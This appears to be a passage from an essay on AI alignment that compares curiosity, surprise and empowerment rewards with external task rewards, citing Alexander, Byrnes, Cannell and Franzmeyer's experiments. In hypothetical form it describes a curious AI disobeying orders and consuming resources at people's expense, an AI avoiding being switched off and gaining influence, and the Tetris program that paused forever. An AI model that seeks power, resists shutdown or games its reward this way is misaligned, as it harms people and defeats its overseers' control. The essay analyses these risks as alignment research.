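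An agent with only intrinsic motivation would also lose interest in people. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they went back to experiments that were less pleasant for the rats. Most curiosity signals in use would have a similar effect, because they give less and less reward for anything as it becomes familiar. An agent rewarded for surprise might stay interested in people, but random noise would give it more reward because noise is harder to predict.

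Training might also fail to make the AI curious in the intended sense. Suppose trainers reward it whenever it does something that looks curious, and it searches for lost Mayan cities and studies the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. With enough power, it could achieve that goal by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left whose positions it didn't know.

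Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI that began as maximally curious would have no reason to obey. A defender of the plan could answer that obedience gives a great deal of power to whoever gives the orders, which Musk was trying to avoid. But Musk would be choosing the AI's goal either way, and with curiosity he couldn't change it later. That seems decisive against making curiosity the whole plan, though Alexander allows that it might have been one part of a larger plan, or a first draft from a very new company.

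Byrnes gives another example of the same conflict: an AI that was curious enough about patterns in the digits of π might want to cover the Earth with computers that calculate more of them, and people would be in the way. The AI wouldn't need to dislike anyone for this to happen, because its reward doesn't include human welfare.

### Whether external reward is any safer

A defender of intrinsic motivation can fairly point out that external rewards go wrong too. Byrnes recalls a program that was trained to survive as long as possible at Tetris and learned to pause the game forever. He also argues that an AI with an admirable goal, such as curing cancer, would have reasons to gain money and influence, avoid being switched off, and learn as much as it could. It might then behave much like a curious AI.

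*Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can have general intelligence without the risk, because increasingly powerful general agents will need to motivate themselves, act autonomously and keep learning throughout their lives. Gwern's fleet of incurious robots and Byrnes's idea of turning curiosity off are reasons to doubt that agents need all of this.

Both kinds of agent are risky, but if an external reward misdescribes what people want, the designers can look for the error and try to correct it. A purely curious agent may have no error to find, because its reward leaves people out. Training it perfectly would only make it better at pursuing that reward without regard for them.

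Cannell, who thinks empowerment is the main driver of human intelligence, agrees that an agent seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous, because it "simply does not care" about people. Cannell proposes keeping empowerment as the measure but rewarding the AI for widening people's options instead of its own.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried something close to this in small simulated worlds, as Cannell recounts. An assistant earned reward for the number of places another agent, the leader, could reach. It had no information about the leader's goal. The assistant learned to open a door for the leader. If it could plan far enough ahead, it also got out of the way, which let the leader collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because a leader in a tunnel has few places to go.

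Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI could make the same mistake on a larger scale. People want options so that they can eventually use them, and using them often leaves fewer. Someone who spends their savings on a year with their friends has fewer options afterwards but may be much happier. An AI that wanted people to have as many options as possible would have a reason to prevent this, or to change people so that they no longer wanted friends.

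Cannell replies that designers could have the AI maximise people's empowerment at a certain date, such as 2048, after which the AI wouldn't care how they used their power. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid that particular problem. Cannell would also give the AI a learned model of what people want in the short term, such as fun, beauty and friendship, to limit what it does before then. This may be a sensible precaution, but it brings back an outside standard of success, so intrinsic reward alone no longer drives the agent.

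### How pure an intrinsic agent can be

The same thing happens, less visibly, in most attempts to build a purely intrinsic agent. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, and as extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action. A purely intrinsic agent is easy to build by that definition. The maximum occupancy principle with α = 0 rewards only the unpredictability of the agent's own actions and has no term for food, points or people.

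But a designer chose that formula over information gain or empowerment, and chose α and the discount factor. As in the mazes, such choices already depend on what the agent is for.

The designer also chooses the world and its rules. Much of the progress that Burda and colleagues' agents made in Mario was due to how people had designed the game. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle would have no reason to eat in a simulation where nothing starves. Someone also decides when to stop training and which trained agents to keep. If they keep the ones that do something useful, they are selecting by an external standard, much as Singh and colleagues did when they counted meals.

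Designers can train an agent without ever giving it a task reward. It is much harder to build one whose behaviour doesn't reflect anyone's purposes, and it isn't clear why anyone would want to. In practice, it matters where designers put those purposes. Other people can read and debate them in a reward function, but are more likely to miss them in the layout of a maze or the rule for ending an episode. Purposes built into the environment this way may also stop guiding the agent once it is somewhere else.

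The robot ant that learned to walk and jump is a good example. Its episode ended whenever its body touched the ground, after which it could no longer vary its actions, so it had a strong incentive to stay on its feet. Without that rule, it could have received just as much reward for its actions by lying on its back and waving its legs.
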